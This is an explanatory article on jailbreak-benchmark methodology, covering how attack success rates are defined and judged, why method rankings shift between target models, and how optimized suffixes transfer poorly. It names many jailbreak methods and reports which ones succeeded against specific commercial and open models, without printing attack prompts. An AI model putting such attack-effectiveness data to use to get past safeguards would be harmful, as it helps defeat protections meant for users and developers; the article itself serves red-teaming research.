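# Why jailbreak method leaderboards reorder from one target model to another

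## What a jailbreak leaderboard measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for working malware. Researchers search for jailbreaks to find weaknesses before other people do and to check whether new safeguards work. They have published dozens of methods for producing jailbreaks. To determine which method is strongest, they run each one on the same list of harmful requests and rank the methods by how often they succeed. A jailbreak leaderboard is a table of these results, with methods along one side and language models along the other.

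The order of methods on a jailbreak leaderboard can depend heavily on the target model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods on four models. A hand-written template that had circulated online ranked first on Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, where it succeeded on 90 percent of requests. The same template succeeded on none of the requests to Llama 2, another open-weight model from that year, while a different method reached 90 percent.

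### Targets, methods and judges

The target model is the language model under attack, together with its settings and safeguards. Changing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) therefore creates a different target for measurement purposes. An attack method is a procedure that turns a harmful request into one or more prompts meant to get past refusal. A judge is the person, word filter or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful goal *G*, a prompt *P* such that JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True. An attack therefore succeeds whenever the judge accepts the response, and judges apply different standards. The crudest word filters accept any response that lacks stock refusal phrases. The judge that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues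 (2024) built for *HarmBench* accepts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if, for example, the resulting code has errors, because they wanted to measure the target's safeguards separately from its competence. Two judges can therefore disagree about the same response, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out.

Attack methods fall into four broad families, according to what they search over and what feedback they use.

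| Family | Searches over | Feedback used | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewordings | A short list of ready-made templates | None | CodeAttack |
| Repeated random variation | Random alterations of the prompt | Only whether an attempt succeeded | Best-of-N |
| Search by a second language model | Prompts that the second model writes and revises | The target's replies | PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM |
| Optimization on the target's internals | Strings of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) | Gradients computed inside the target | GCG |

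PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, TAP for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and GCG for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. ReNeLLM fits its family only loosely. Its second model may rewrite a request several times, guided by a check on the prompt alone, before the target receives anything, according to *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, with a separate class for methods that adapt their prompts without consulting the target. It also sorts methods by how the prompt disguises its purpose.

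Sorting methods by feedback separates those that produce the same prompts for every target from those that don't. A fixed template is the same for every target. PAIR and GCG are procedures that use feedback from the target, so the prompts they produce differ from one column of the leaderboard to the next.

The families also need different levels of access. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish access to a model's parameters, access only to its replies, and no access while the attack is being built. GCG needs the parameters, so nobody outside the developer can run it on a closed commercial model. Outsiders have to build the prompts on an open model and try them on the closed one. An attack built on one model and scored on another is called a transfer attack. A direct attack is built with access to the model it is scored on.

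Leaderboards do not always separate direct attacks from transfer attacks. JailbreakBench lists GCG's results in one row under one name, but the 80 percent on Vicuna comes from a direct attack, while the 47 percent on GPT-3.5 and 4 percent on GPT-4 come from prompts built on Vicuna. HarmBench lists a transfer version of GCG separately, which is clearer. However, its developers built that version on two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models at once and then scored it on those four as well, so the "transfer" results in those four columns come from a direct attack.

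### The attack success rate

The number in each cell is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the method succeeded under stated rules. Take *n* requests, and let the method draw at most *B* responses from the target for each. Write *y*<sub>*i,b*</sub> for the response to attempt *b* at request *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and let the judge *J* return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the form that He and colleagues use,

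$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le b\le B} J(x_i, y_{i,b}).$$

Taking the maximum means that a request counts if at least one response is accepted. The result is therefore a fraction of requests, not responses, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

Suppose a method draws three responses for each of ten requests. The judge rejects all three responses for six requests, accepts all three for two, and accepts only the last for the remaining two. Four of the ten requests have at least one accepted response, so the ASR is 40 percent, although the judge accepted only eight of the thirty responses (27 percent). If the method had drawn only the first response for each request, it would have scored 20 percent.

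Papers do not always use this formula. HarmBench averages over test cases, meaning finished prompts, so a method with several prompts for one request gets partial credit when only some of them work. Even the more specific label "Top-1 ASR" has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. Others use it for the success rate of the single best variant across all requests, which can never be higher. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports both figures for PAIR on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using each of the three instruction templates that PAIR's developers released for its attacker model. After three rounds of revision, the best template had succeeded on 69 percent of requests, while at least one of the three had succeeded on 88 percent.

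The same experiment shows why a leaderboard row can be hard to interpret. Anyone running PAIR must choose a template, a number of rounds, a number of parallel searches and a second model. Maple and colleagues tried nine combinations of template and rounds on Mistral-7B. The average ASR was 39.7 percent, while the best combination reached 69 percent. A leaderboard score for PAIR comes from one combination of settings, usually one that somebody selected.

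### What the 2024 benchmarks standardized

Before 2024 most papers on jailbreaking used their own requests, judge and settings. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups in earlier work and found that papers rarely compared the same methods. They also found that changing the maximum length of the target's response could shift the ASR by up to 30 percent under the phrase-matching judges then in use. Their benchmark, HarmBench, fixed that length at 512 tokens. It supplied 510 requests, made targets always choose the most probable token, and scored ordinary text requests with one classifier that agreed with human labels about 93 percent of the time. Its rules reserve 410 of the requests for final testing and forbid tuning methods on them. The first release covered 18 methods and 33 models.

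JailbreakBench followed within months with 100 requests, fixed system prompts, a public archive of the prompts each attack produced, and a website that ranks the entries. To pick a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of three expert annotators. They chose Llama-3-70B, which matched the majority on 90.7 percent of examples.

Both benchmarks left the attacks largely unchanged. HarmBench ran most methods from their inventors' original code. Where a method relied on a closed commercial model as a helper, Mazeika and colleagues substituted the open model Mixtral 8x7B to save money, and they acknowledge that this can make some methods weaker. JailbreakBench put no limits on a method's settings because its developers wanted to admit attacks designed for particular defenses, which cannot share one implementation. As a result, the average number of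 queries per request in its Vicuna results ranges from 2 for one method to 256,000 for GCG. The figure of 2 excludes the queries used to prepare that method's starting prompt.

Fang and colleagues' 2026 leaderboard tests 30 attacks on 10 models with one set of requests and one judge, but it still runs each attack at the settings from its original paper. This is a defensible way to test a method as its inventors intended. It also means that a method's rank reflects both its underlying idea and the resources its inventors happened to allow it. For this reason, He and colleagues object that a shared dataset and judge do not equalize the resources each attack may use.

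### When two success rates can be compared

Two numbers produced under a shared setup are not necessarily comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use ideas from statistics and social science measurement to work out what else is needed. They start with a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40 percent on the standard one. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better also concerns patients outside it. That claim is also unsupported if the 65 percent refers to survival after two years and the 40 percent to survival after three. The same cautions apply when comparing a jailbreak method with an ASR of 0.65 to one with an ASR of 0.40.

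On this account an ASR is an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability. Three things determine that quantity:

- a success criterion *s*, which settles for any response whether it really amounts to the behavior the developer wanted to prevent;
- a distribution *D* of harmful requests, which settles what kinds of request matter and how often each kind comes up;
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access, the number of attempts and whether the attack is direct or transferred.

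In the simplest case the method rewords each request once and the target answers once. If *L* is the target and τ the rewording, the quantity is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,s(x,\,L(\tau(x))) = 1\,\big],$$

the chance that a request drawn from *D*, once reworded, gets a response from *L* that meets the criterion. No benchmark observes *s* or *D* directly. It uses a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*.

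Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying quantities. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its underlying quantity.

Even with flawless judges and request lists, a comparison can fail to measure both methods in the same way. In one published case, researchers counted a request as a success for their own method if any of 392 responses passed, but allowed the rival method only one response. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar flaw. If a model complies more often with requests for adult content than with requests for hate speech, that may be only because the people who wrote the adult-content requests wrote easier ones.

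An ASR can be invalid because of the requests used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier comparison of 17 methods. With no attack at all, success rates on this list had ranged from 31 to 52 percent depending on the model, which suggests that many of the requests were not forbidden. They checked the ten requests about political activity against the OpenAI usage policy the list relied on. Compliance would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two. Many of the ten only asked whether the model could do something, without asking it to do so. An ASR on such a list partly measures how often a model answers questions it was free to answer. Judges are the other source of invalid measurements, particularly when their error rates differ between models or methods.

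Standardization alone cannot fix this. If a developer has trained a new model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in that model as in the old one. The distribution of requests is also less well defined than the formula suggests. The HarmBench team wrote its requests by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies, and did not sample them from a larger population. Extending a HarmBench score to harmful requests in general is therefore a judgment, not a statistical inference.

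These requirements apply to comparisons. A single working prompt is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

### Best on this model, best in general, best on the next model

People who consult a leaderboard may take a method's first place as support for any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that a method is best on one model, meaning that it has the highest attack success probability on that target under a stated criterion, set of requests and conditions. One column of a leaderboard can support this claim if the comparison is coherent and valid and the lead is larger than chance would produce. On 100 requests, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of five percentage points, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

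Calling a method best in general is a claim about a set of target models, and someone has to choose which models to include and how much each one counts. The usual approach is to average each method's results across the target models, which can mislead when methods are missing results for different models. In the HarmBench table for all text requests, GCG has the highest average, 54.3 percent, and the transfer version of TAP has 48.3 percent. But GCG's average covers only the 19 models on which the HarmBench team ran it directly, while the average for TAP's transfer version covers 29, including three Claude models on which it almost always failed. On the 19 models that both methods faced, the transfer version of TAP averages 53.6 percent, which reduces GCG's lead from six points to less than one.

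The claim that a method will be best on the next model is a forecast about a model the leaderboard doesn't include yet. It matters most to a team choosing how to test a model before release. The evidence for it has to come from how well the rankings on earlier models predicted the rankings on later ones. The forecast must also specify what the team would carry over to the new model. With a fixed template, that can only be the template itself. With PAIR or GCG, the team could rerun the procedure on the new model or reuse prompts built on an old one, and a method that does well when rerun may do badly when its old prompts are reused.

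## How much the rankings change between target models

A leaderboard can help predict the best jailbreak method on a new model only if the methods rank similarly on the models already tested. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are with a single number.

### Counting reversals with Kendall's tau

Suppose *k* methods have each run on the same two targets. The methods form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the same method has the higher success rate on both targets, and discordant if one method wins on the first target and the other wins on the second. If *C* pairs are concordant and *D* are discordant,

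$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{k(k-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Each discordant pair is a rank reversal, so without ties the share of pairs that reverse is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.5 means a quarter of the pairs change order between the two targets. A tau of 0 means half do, which is the average for two unrelated rankings.

The evaluation by He and colleagues is a good place to apply the measure, because it gives every method the same cap on responses from the target. Each separately generated response counts toward the cap, including refusals and responses that arrive together in one batch, and the attack on a request stops at its first success. Methods with a short list of fixed templates stop when the templates run out. Every method that needs a second language model uses the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment the researchers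 used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, a cap of 20 responses per request, and GPT-4o as the judge. Four established methods had these success rates, in percent:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 96 | 83 | 31 | 54 | 21 |
| CodeAttack | 86 | 76 | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| TAP | 60 | 31 | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| Best-of-N | 33 | 36 | 7 | 2 | 12 |

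The first two targets are the smaller and larger versions of an open-weight model from OpenAI. On the smaller one the order is ReNeLLM, CodeAttack, TAP, Best-of-N. On the larger one TAP and Best-of-N swap places and nothing else changes. Five of the six pairs are therefore concordant and one is discordant, which gives τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 the order is TAP, ReNeLLM, Best-of-N, CodeAttack. Compared with gpt-oss-120b, four of the six pairs have reversed, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. The same calculation for every pair of targets gives:

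| | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| GPT-5 | | | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | | 0.33 |

The average rank correlation between targets is 0.2, which means that two of these methods swap order from one target to another 40 percent of the time. Rankings can differ even between models from the same developer. The ranking on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is as close to the ranking on Google's Gemini as to the ranking on the larger gpt-oss model, and it has no correlation with the ranking on OpenAI's GPT-5.

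Tau gives every reversal the same weight, however narrow. CodeAttack beats ReNeLLM on GPT-5 by two requests out of 100 and loses to Best-of-N on Claude by one. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Other reversals are much too large to dismiss as chance. TAP beats ReNeLLM by 19 points on GPT-5 and by 22 on Claude, but loses to it by 36, 52 and 42 points on the other three targets. CodeAttack leads TAP by 26 and 45 points on the two gpt-oss models and trails it by 17 on GPT-5 and 32 on Claude.

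Tau also depends on which methods are on the list. The same experiment included ReCode, a method developed by He and colleagues, which came first on four of the targets and tied for first on gpt-oss-20b. Adding ReCode raises tau between gpt-oss-120b and Claude from −0.33 to 0.2, although the order of the other four methods differs between these two targets exactly as much as before. A leaderboard can look stable because it includes a few methods that are far better or far worse than the rest.

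### Eleven methods on HarmBench

He and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, with 11 methods, 200 HarmBench requests and a cap of 100 responses per request. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
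| CodeAttack | 95.5 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| CipherChat | 84.5 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 54.5 |
| TAP | 91.5 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 85.0 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0 | 89.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 72.5 |
| PAIR | 79.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 78.5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5 | 82.5 | 27.0 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 29.5 |
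| DeepInception | 56.5 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 34.0 |

The rankings agree much more closely here. With the standard correction for ties, tau ranges from 0.37, between the small Llama model and GPT-4o, to 0.73, between the two Llama models. The average is 0.57, so about a fifth of the method pairs change order when the target changes. ReNeLLM ranks first on all five targets, and AutoDAN and DeepInception are in the bottom three on all five.

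Methods between those extremes change rank a lot. Best-of-N ties for second on the small Llama model but comes eighth on GPT-4o, while CipherChat rises from seventh to second. Rainbow Teaming, which uses a second language model to build a varied archive of attack prompts, falls the most. It succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 70B, second only to ReNeLLM, but on none of the requests to gpt-oss-120b.

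The zero comes from one combination of requests and second model, and a leaderboard with only that combination would exaggerate the method's fall. When He and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming against gpt-oss-120b with the JailbreakBench requests instead, it succeeded on 47 percent. When they kept the HarmBench requests but replaced the second model with Mistral-7B, it succeeded on 22 percent. The method still does badly on this target in most versions of the experiment. The version with Mistral-7B, for example, succeeded on 96 percent of requests against Llama 3.1 70B.

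The requests, the cap and the judge also changed between the two tables, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the targets alone. Such changes can reorder methods even when the target stays the same. On gpt-oss-20b with the JailbreakBench requests, Best-of-N beat TAP by 79 percent to 56 percent with 100 responses and Llama Guard 4 as judge, but lost by 33 percent to 60 percent with 20 responses and GPT-4o as judge.

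### Which differences can reorder a list

Some differences between targets cannot change the order of methods at all. To see which ones can, it helps to split each success rate into parts. Let *y*<sub>*at*</sub> be the measured success rate of attack *a* on target *t*. Then

$$y_{at} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_t + \gamma_{at} + \varepsilon_{at}.$$

Here μ is the average of the whole table. The attack's general strength, α<sub>*a*</sub>, is how far its average over the targets lies above or below μ. The target's general weakness, β<sub>*t*</sub>, is how far its average over the attacks lies above or below μ. The attack-target interaction, γ<sub>*at*</sub>, is how much better or worse the attack does on this target than its strength and the target's weakness would predict. The last term is error, which comes from the limited number of requests and from randomness in the attack and the target.

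Now compare two attacks, *a* and *b*, on the same target:

$$y_{at} - y_{bt} = (\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + (\gamma_{at} - \gamma_{bt}) + (\varepsilon_{at} - \varepsilon_{bt}).$$

The target's weakness drops out of the gap between two attacks because it affects both equally. The difference in the attacks' general strength remains, but it is the same for every target. Without interaction or error, the stronger attack would therefore rank higher on every target, and tau would always be 1. Two attacks switch ranks only when interaction or error outweighs their difference in strength.

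If a judge regularly misclassifies the responses that one attack gets from one model, those errors are included in the interaction term γ. An interaction in the data therefore doesn't necessarily come from the target's safeguards.

The equation also needs a suitable scale. Success rates cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, so when a target is very resistant, all the methods score near zero and the gaps between them shrink. On raw percentages this looks like an interaction, even if the target has no particular resistance to any one method. Statisticians often replace the success probability *p* with its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit. Changing the scale can make an interaction look larger or smaller, but it cannot remove a reversal, because a higher percentage always has higher log odds. Reversals are therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than changes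 in the size of the gap between two methods.

Even on raw percentages, the decomposition helps to explain why He and colleagues' two tables differ in stability. The variation in each table divides as follows:

| Source of variation | Four methods | Eleven methods |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strength | 25% | 55% |
| Target weakness | 50% | 23% |
| Interaction and error | 25% | 22% |

In the table of four methods, the interaction between method and target model, together with error, accounts for a quarter of the variation, as much as the methods' general strength. For example, given TAP's average and Claude's average, TAP should have succeeded on about 22 percent of requests to Claude, but it succeeded on 43 percent. ReNeLLM should have succeeded on 39 percent but reached only 21 percent. With 100 requests, sampling error would explain only about a twentieth of the variation due to interaction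 and error.

Interaction and error together typically amount to about 18 percentage points in both tables, but the methods' averages are more spread out in the larger one. Their standard deviation is 25 points there, compared with 16 in the smaller table, because the larger table includes methods that average 24 and 28 percent alongside one that averages 99. Its ranking is more stable mainly because more of its pairs of methods have averages that are far apart. For two methods with similar averages, the larger table is no better than the smaller one at predicting which will do better on a new target.

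A formal test for an interaction compares two statistical models, one with the interaction term and one without. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies this kind of test to prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. It compares two hiding places, a schema and ordinary data, across 13 AI models, using logistic regression on the success or failure of 6,830 attempts. Adding the interaction between AI model and hiding place improved the fit by 1,036, on a scale where chance alone would produce an improvement of about 12. Neither hiding place was more dangerous for every model. The size of this effect does not carry over to jailbreaks, but the same test would work on a jailbreak leaderboard that publishes its individual attempts.

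### Thirty attacks on ten models

The broadest evidence on interactions comes from Fang and colleagues. Jailbreak methods appear faster than people can add them to a benchmark by hand, so they built a system of AI agents that reads a paper, plans an implementation, writes the code and checks it against the plan. They reproduced 30 attacks, 22 with the help of the original code and 8 from the text of the paper alone. They then ran all 30 on ten targets, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. The requests came from AdvBench, an older list of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o was the judge.

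To check the reproductions, they first ran each attack under conditions close to those in its original paper. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and the typical difference was 5.7 points. The reproductions are therefore accurate enough for counting how many attacks work on many models, but less reliable for deciding which of two similar attacks should rank higher.

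Twenty of the 30 attacks had a success rate of at least 50 percent on six or more of the ten targets, and 13 reached 70 percent on six or more. The strongest attacks exceeded 90 percent on as many as eight targets. Every attack reached at least 50 percent on GPT-3.5.

On the newer targets, success rates differ much more from attack to attack. The average on GPT-5.1 was 29.5 percent, but individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent, and six of them, including TAP, never succeeded. GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant target, with an average of 9 percent and 15 attacks at zero. Yet the Mousetrap attack succeeded on 82 percent of requests to that model and the RTS attack on 51 percent. Together they account for almost half of the 30 attacks' successes on it. One version of the JAIL-CON attack had the highest success rate on GPT-5.1 but failed on every request to GPT-OSS-120B.

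Fang and colleagues take wide spreads of this kind as a sign of strong interaction between attack and target. One of their examples is EquaCode, an attack that disguises requests as equations and code, whose success rate ranges from 2 percent on GPT-OSS-120B to 100 percent on GPT-3.5. But these are the most and least resistant targets in the study, so a difference in general weakness could produce much of that range. Their JAIL-CON example is stronger evidence, because JAIL-CON beats Mousetrap on GPT-5.1 but loses to it by 82 points on GPT-OSS-120B, and a difference in general weakness cannot reverse the order of two attacks.

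Whole families of attacks also change rank between targets. Averaged over all ten targets, the family that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies had the highest success rate, at 60 percent. It beat methods that draw many random variations by 71.5 percent to 45 on GPT-4, but lost to them by 50.9 percent to 26.8 on GPT-5.1.

However, the reversal on GPT-5.1 depends on very few attacks. The random-variation family has only five members, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON, which scored 94 and 90 percent on that model. The other three average about 24 percent, slightly less than the family that uses the target's replies. The data therefore show that GPT-5.1 is unusually vulnerable to JAIL-CON, but they are much weaker evidence that it is to random variation as a strategy.

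Attacks that wrap a request in code, equations or another formal structure were the most successful type of disguise, with an average success rate of 66 percent over all targets, but they averaged 2 percent on GPT-OSS-120B. That average came from three attacks and does not predict how other formal disguises will do on the same model. CodeAttack, which also hides requests in code, reached 76 percent on GPT-OSS-120B in He and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o was again the judge.

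Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its default budget. PAIR and an attack called GTA had high success rates but used many more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode. Equal budgets could raise or lower an attack's success rates across all targets. They could also change the interactions between attacks and targets, because extra attempts help more on some targets than on others.

### What averages over targets leave out

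A table that only averages attack success over target models cannot show whether the ranking holds on any one model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested 11 attacks on eight open-weight models. They withheld the attacks' identities to avoid helping attackers, and they reported success by type of attack only as an average over the eight models. Role-play prompts and structured wrappers had the highest averages. These two types may have led on every model, or especially high success on a few models may have raised their averages.

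The benchmark's other results suggest that the models did respond differently. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models and by 7.6 points on average over all eight. The average change on the five larger models must therefore have been close to zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacked prompts than to the plain requests. The researchers could not tell whether those three models had recognized the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given answers that the automated judge misclassified.

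*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar case for a single type of attack. Prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona did worse than harmful requests with no jailbreak on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the two most advanced of the six target models.

A method can also have the highest average success rate while rarely ranking first on individual models. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, compared 13 attacks on ten models. LLM-Adaptive, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its next word to search for better prompts, came first or tied for first on six models, succeeding on at least 91 percent of requests to each. But it succeeded on only 5 percent of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none to Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. ActorBreaker, which works over several turns of conversation, came first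 on only one model but succeeded on at least 25 percent of requests to every model. It averaged 61 percent, compared with 58 percent for LLM-Adaptive.

The averages are little help in choosing between these two methods. LLM-Adaptive wins by 15 to 31 points on six models and loses by 25 to 73 points on the other four, so the better choice depends on which group the next target model resembles. Three of the four models where it lost were among the newest in the study.

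Xu and colleagues propose a measure of how unevenly an attack's success is spread. For each of *N* models, divide the attack's success rate on that model by the sum of its success rates on all of them. This gives the model's share of the attack's total success, *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\mathrm{CIPA} = q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots + q_N^2.$$

With ten models, the index is 0.1 for an attack that works equally well on all of them and 1 for an attack that works on only one. ActorBreaker has an index of 0.11 and LLM-Adaptive 0.16. The index is a useful warning alongside an average, but it does not isolate the interaction. Some of the ten models resist nearly every attack, so an attack whose success followed each model's general weakness would have an index of about 0.12. The index also does not measure overall strength. Best-of-N, the weakest attack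 in the study with an average of 18 percent, has the same index as LLM-Adaptive.

### Where the order holds

The order is most dependable for methods that differ widely in general strength, usually those at the top and bottom of a list. In both of He and colleagues' tables, ReNeLLM beats Best-of-N on every target. It also led on all five targets of the larger comparison when the researchers changed the requests, the second model, or both. In Xu and colleagues' results, ReNeLLM ranks in the top three on eight of the ten models, while Best-of-N never ranks above eighth out of 13.

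Even these positions have exceptions. ReNeLLM came third of four on GPT-5, and in Xu and colleagues' study its success rate was zero on Qwen2.5-Max but above 80 percent on two other Qwen models. A low position may not carry over to another study either. Best-of-N came last on average in Xu and colleagues' comparison but fourth of 11 in He and colleagues' larger one, where its success rate averaged 81 percent when it could draw 100 responses.

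Most reversals happen in the middle of the list, where the differences between methods are small. In the table of 11 methods, TAP, Rainbow Teaming, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR have averages between 61 and 70 percent. Within this group, three of the four methods rank first on at least one target, and Rainbow Teaming ranks first on three targets and last on the other two.

Rankings change somewhat even between closely related models tested on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares the rankings of 91 fixed jailbreak templates across models. It uses Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, corrected for the noise in each model's results. The correlation was 0.98 for the most closely matched pairs, which the paper calls "MZ twins" after identical twins, 0.74 for other pairs trained by the same recipe, and 0.71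 for pairs trained by different recipes. Spearman's correlation tends to be higher than Kendall's tau for the same data. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 0.71 corresponds to a tau of about 0.5, close to the average in He and colleagues' larger table.

The difference between 0.74 and 0.71 is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so knowing that two models shared a training recipe was little help in predicting whether the templates would rank similarly on both. Knowing that they shared a base model, the model developers start safety training from, helped more. A template that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work on others with the same base. The templates were fixed in advance, so attacks adapting to their targets can't explain any of these differences in ranking.

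## Attacks tuned to one target

Researchers develop most jailbreak attacks by trial and error against particular models. These attacks can overfit, meaning they work well on the cases used in development but not on new ones. This can happen in two ways.

Prompt overfitting occurs when an attack optimizes a prompt on one model and the prompt exploits details specific to that model. For example, when GCG runs on a single model, its search does not favor token strings that also work on other models. Method overfitting occurs when researchers develop an attack procedure on a few familiar models and keep the design and default settings that worked best on them. Even if the procedure writes new prompts for every target, it writes them in a way that suited those first few models.

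Either kind of overfitting can put a method near the top of the ranking on its development target and well down elsewhere. In the decomposition of success rates, overfitting adds to the interaction term γ for the development target, which lifts the method above rivals of equal general strength. That advantage disappears on another model, where a feature that helped on the first may even hurt. Rerunning an attack on each new target removes prompt overfitting, but method overfitting remains because the design and settings stay the same.

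### The poor transfer of optimized suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, which optimizes a suffix of tokens added to the end of a request. The suffixes reliably jailbroke the models they were optimized on and showed "a notable degree of transfer" to closed models. Many researchers came to believe that one suffix could work on almost any model.

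Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They built suffixes on the same combinations of source models as the 2023 paper and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero. Building the suffixes on models with more thorough safety training did not help. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the original transfer to GPT-3.5, but their other results show that transfer is much less general than people had assumed.

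*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual optimization objective constrains the response more than a successful jailbreak requires, and that this steers the search toward prompts that work only on the source model.

Transfer was still uneven in the 2026 experiments of *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. These success rates, in percent, are for attacks that optimize prompts on a substitute model, with up to 15 attempts per request:

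| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 19 | 26 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| I-GCG | 91 | 3 | 8 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain request | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |

On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the five attacks did no better than repeating the plain request. DSN beat Adaptive by 95 points on Llama 2 but lost to it by 70 on Llama 3. This reversal could come from prompts fitted to different source models or from differences in how the two Llama models refuse.

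### Overfitting or a stronger target

Poor transfer alone does not prove overfitting. A suffix built on a weak model may fail on a strong one because nearly every attack fails there. Xu and colleagues measure transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on the target by its success rate on the source model, and this ratio falls whether the attack is overfitted to the source or the target resists most attacks.

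A direct attack on the target helps to separate the two explanations. Let *D*<sub>*s*</sub> and *D*<sub>*t*</sub> be the success rates of an attack built and scored on the source model *s* and on the target *t*, and let *T*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> be the success rate of prompts built on *s* and scored on *t*. The loss in transfer then splits into two parts:

$$D_s - T_{s\to t} = (D_s - D_t) + (D_t - T_{s\to t}).$$

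The first part is how much harder the target is to attack than the source when the attacker can work on each directly. The second is how much less effective the prompt is because it was built on a different model.

Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B in turn as the source, so their results supply all the numbers for this pair. With a lightly modified GCG, the success rates in percent were:

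| Prompts built on | Scored on Llama 3 | Scored on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2.5 | 50.8 |

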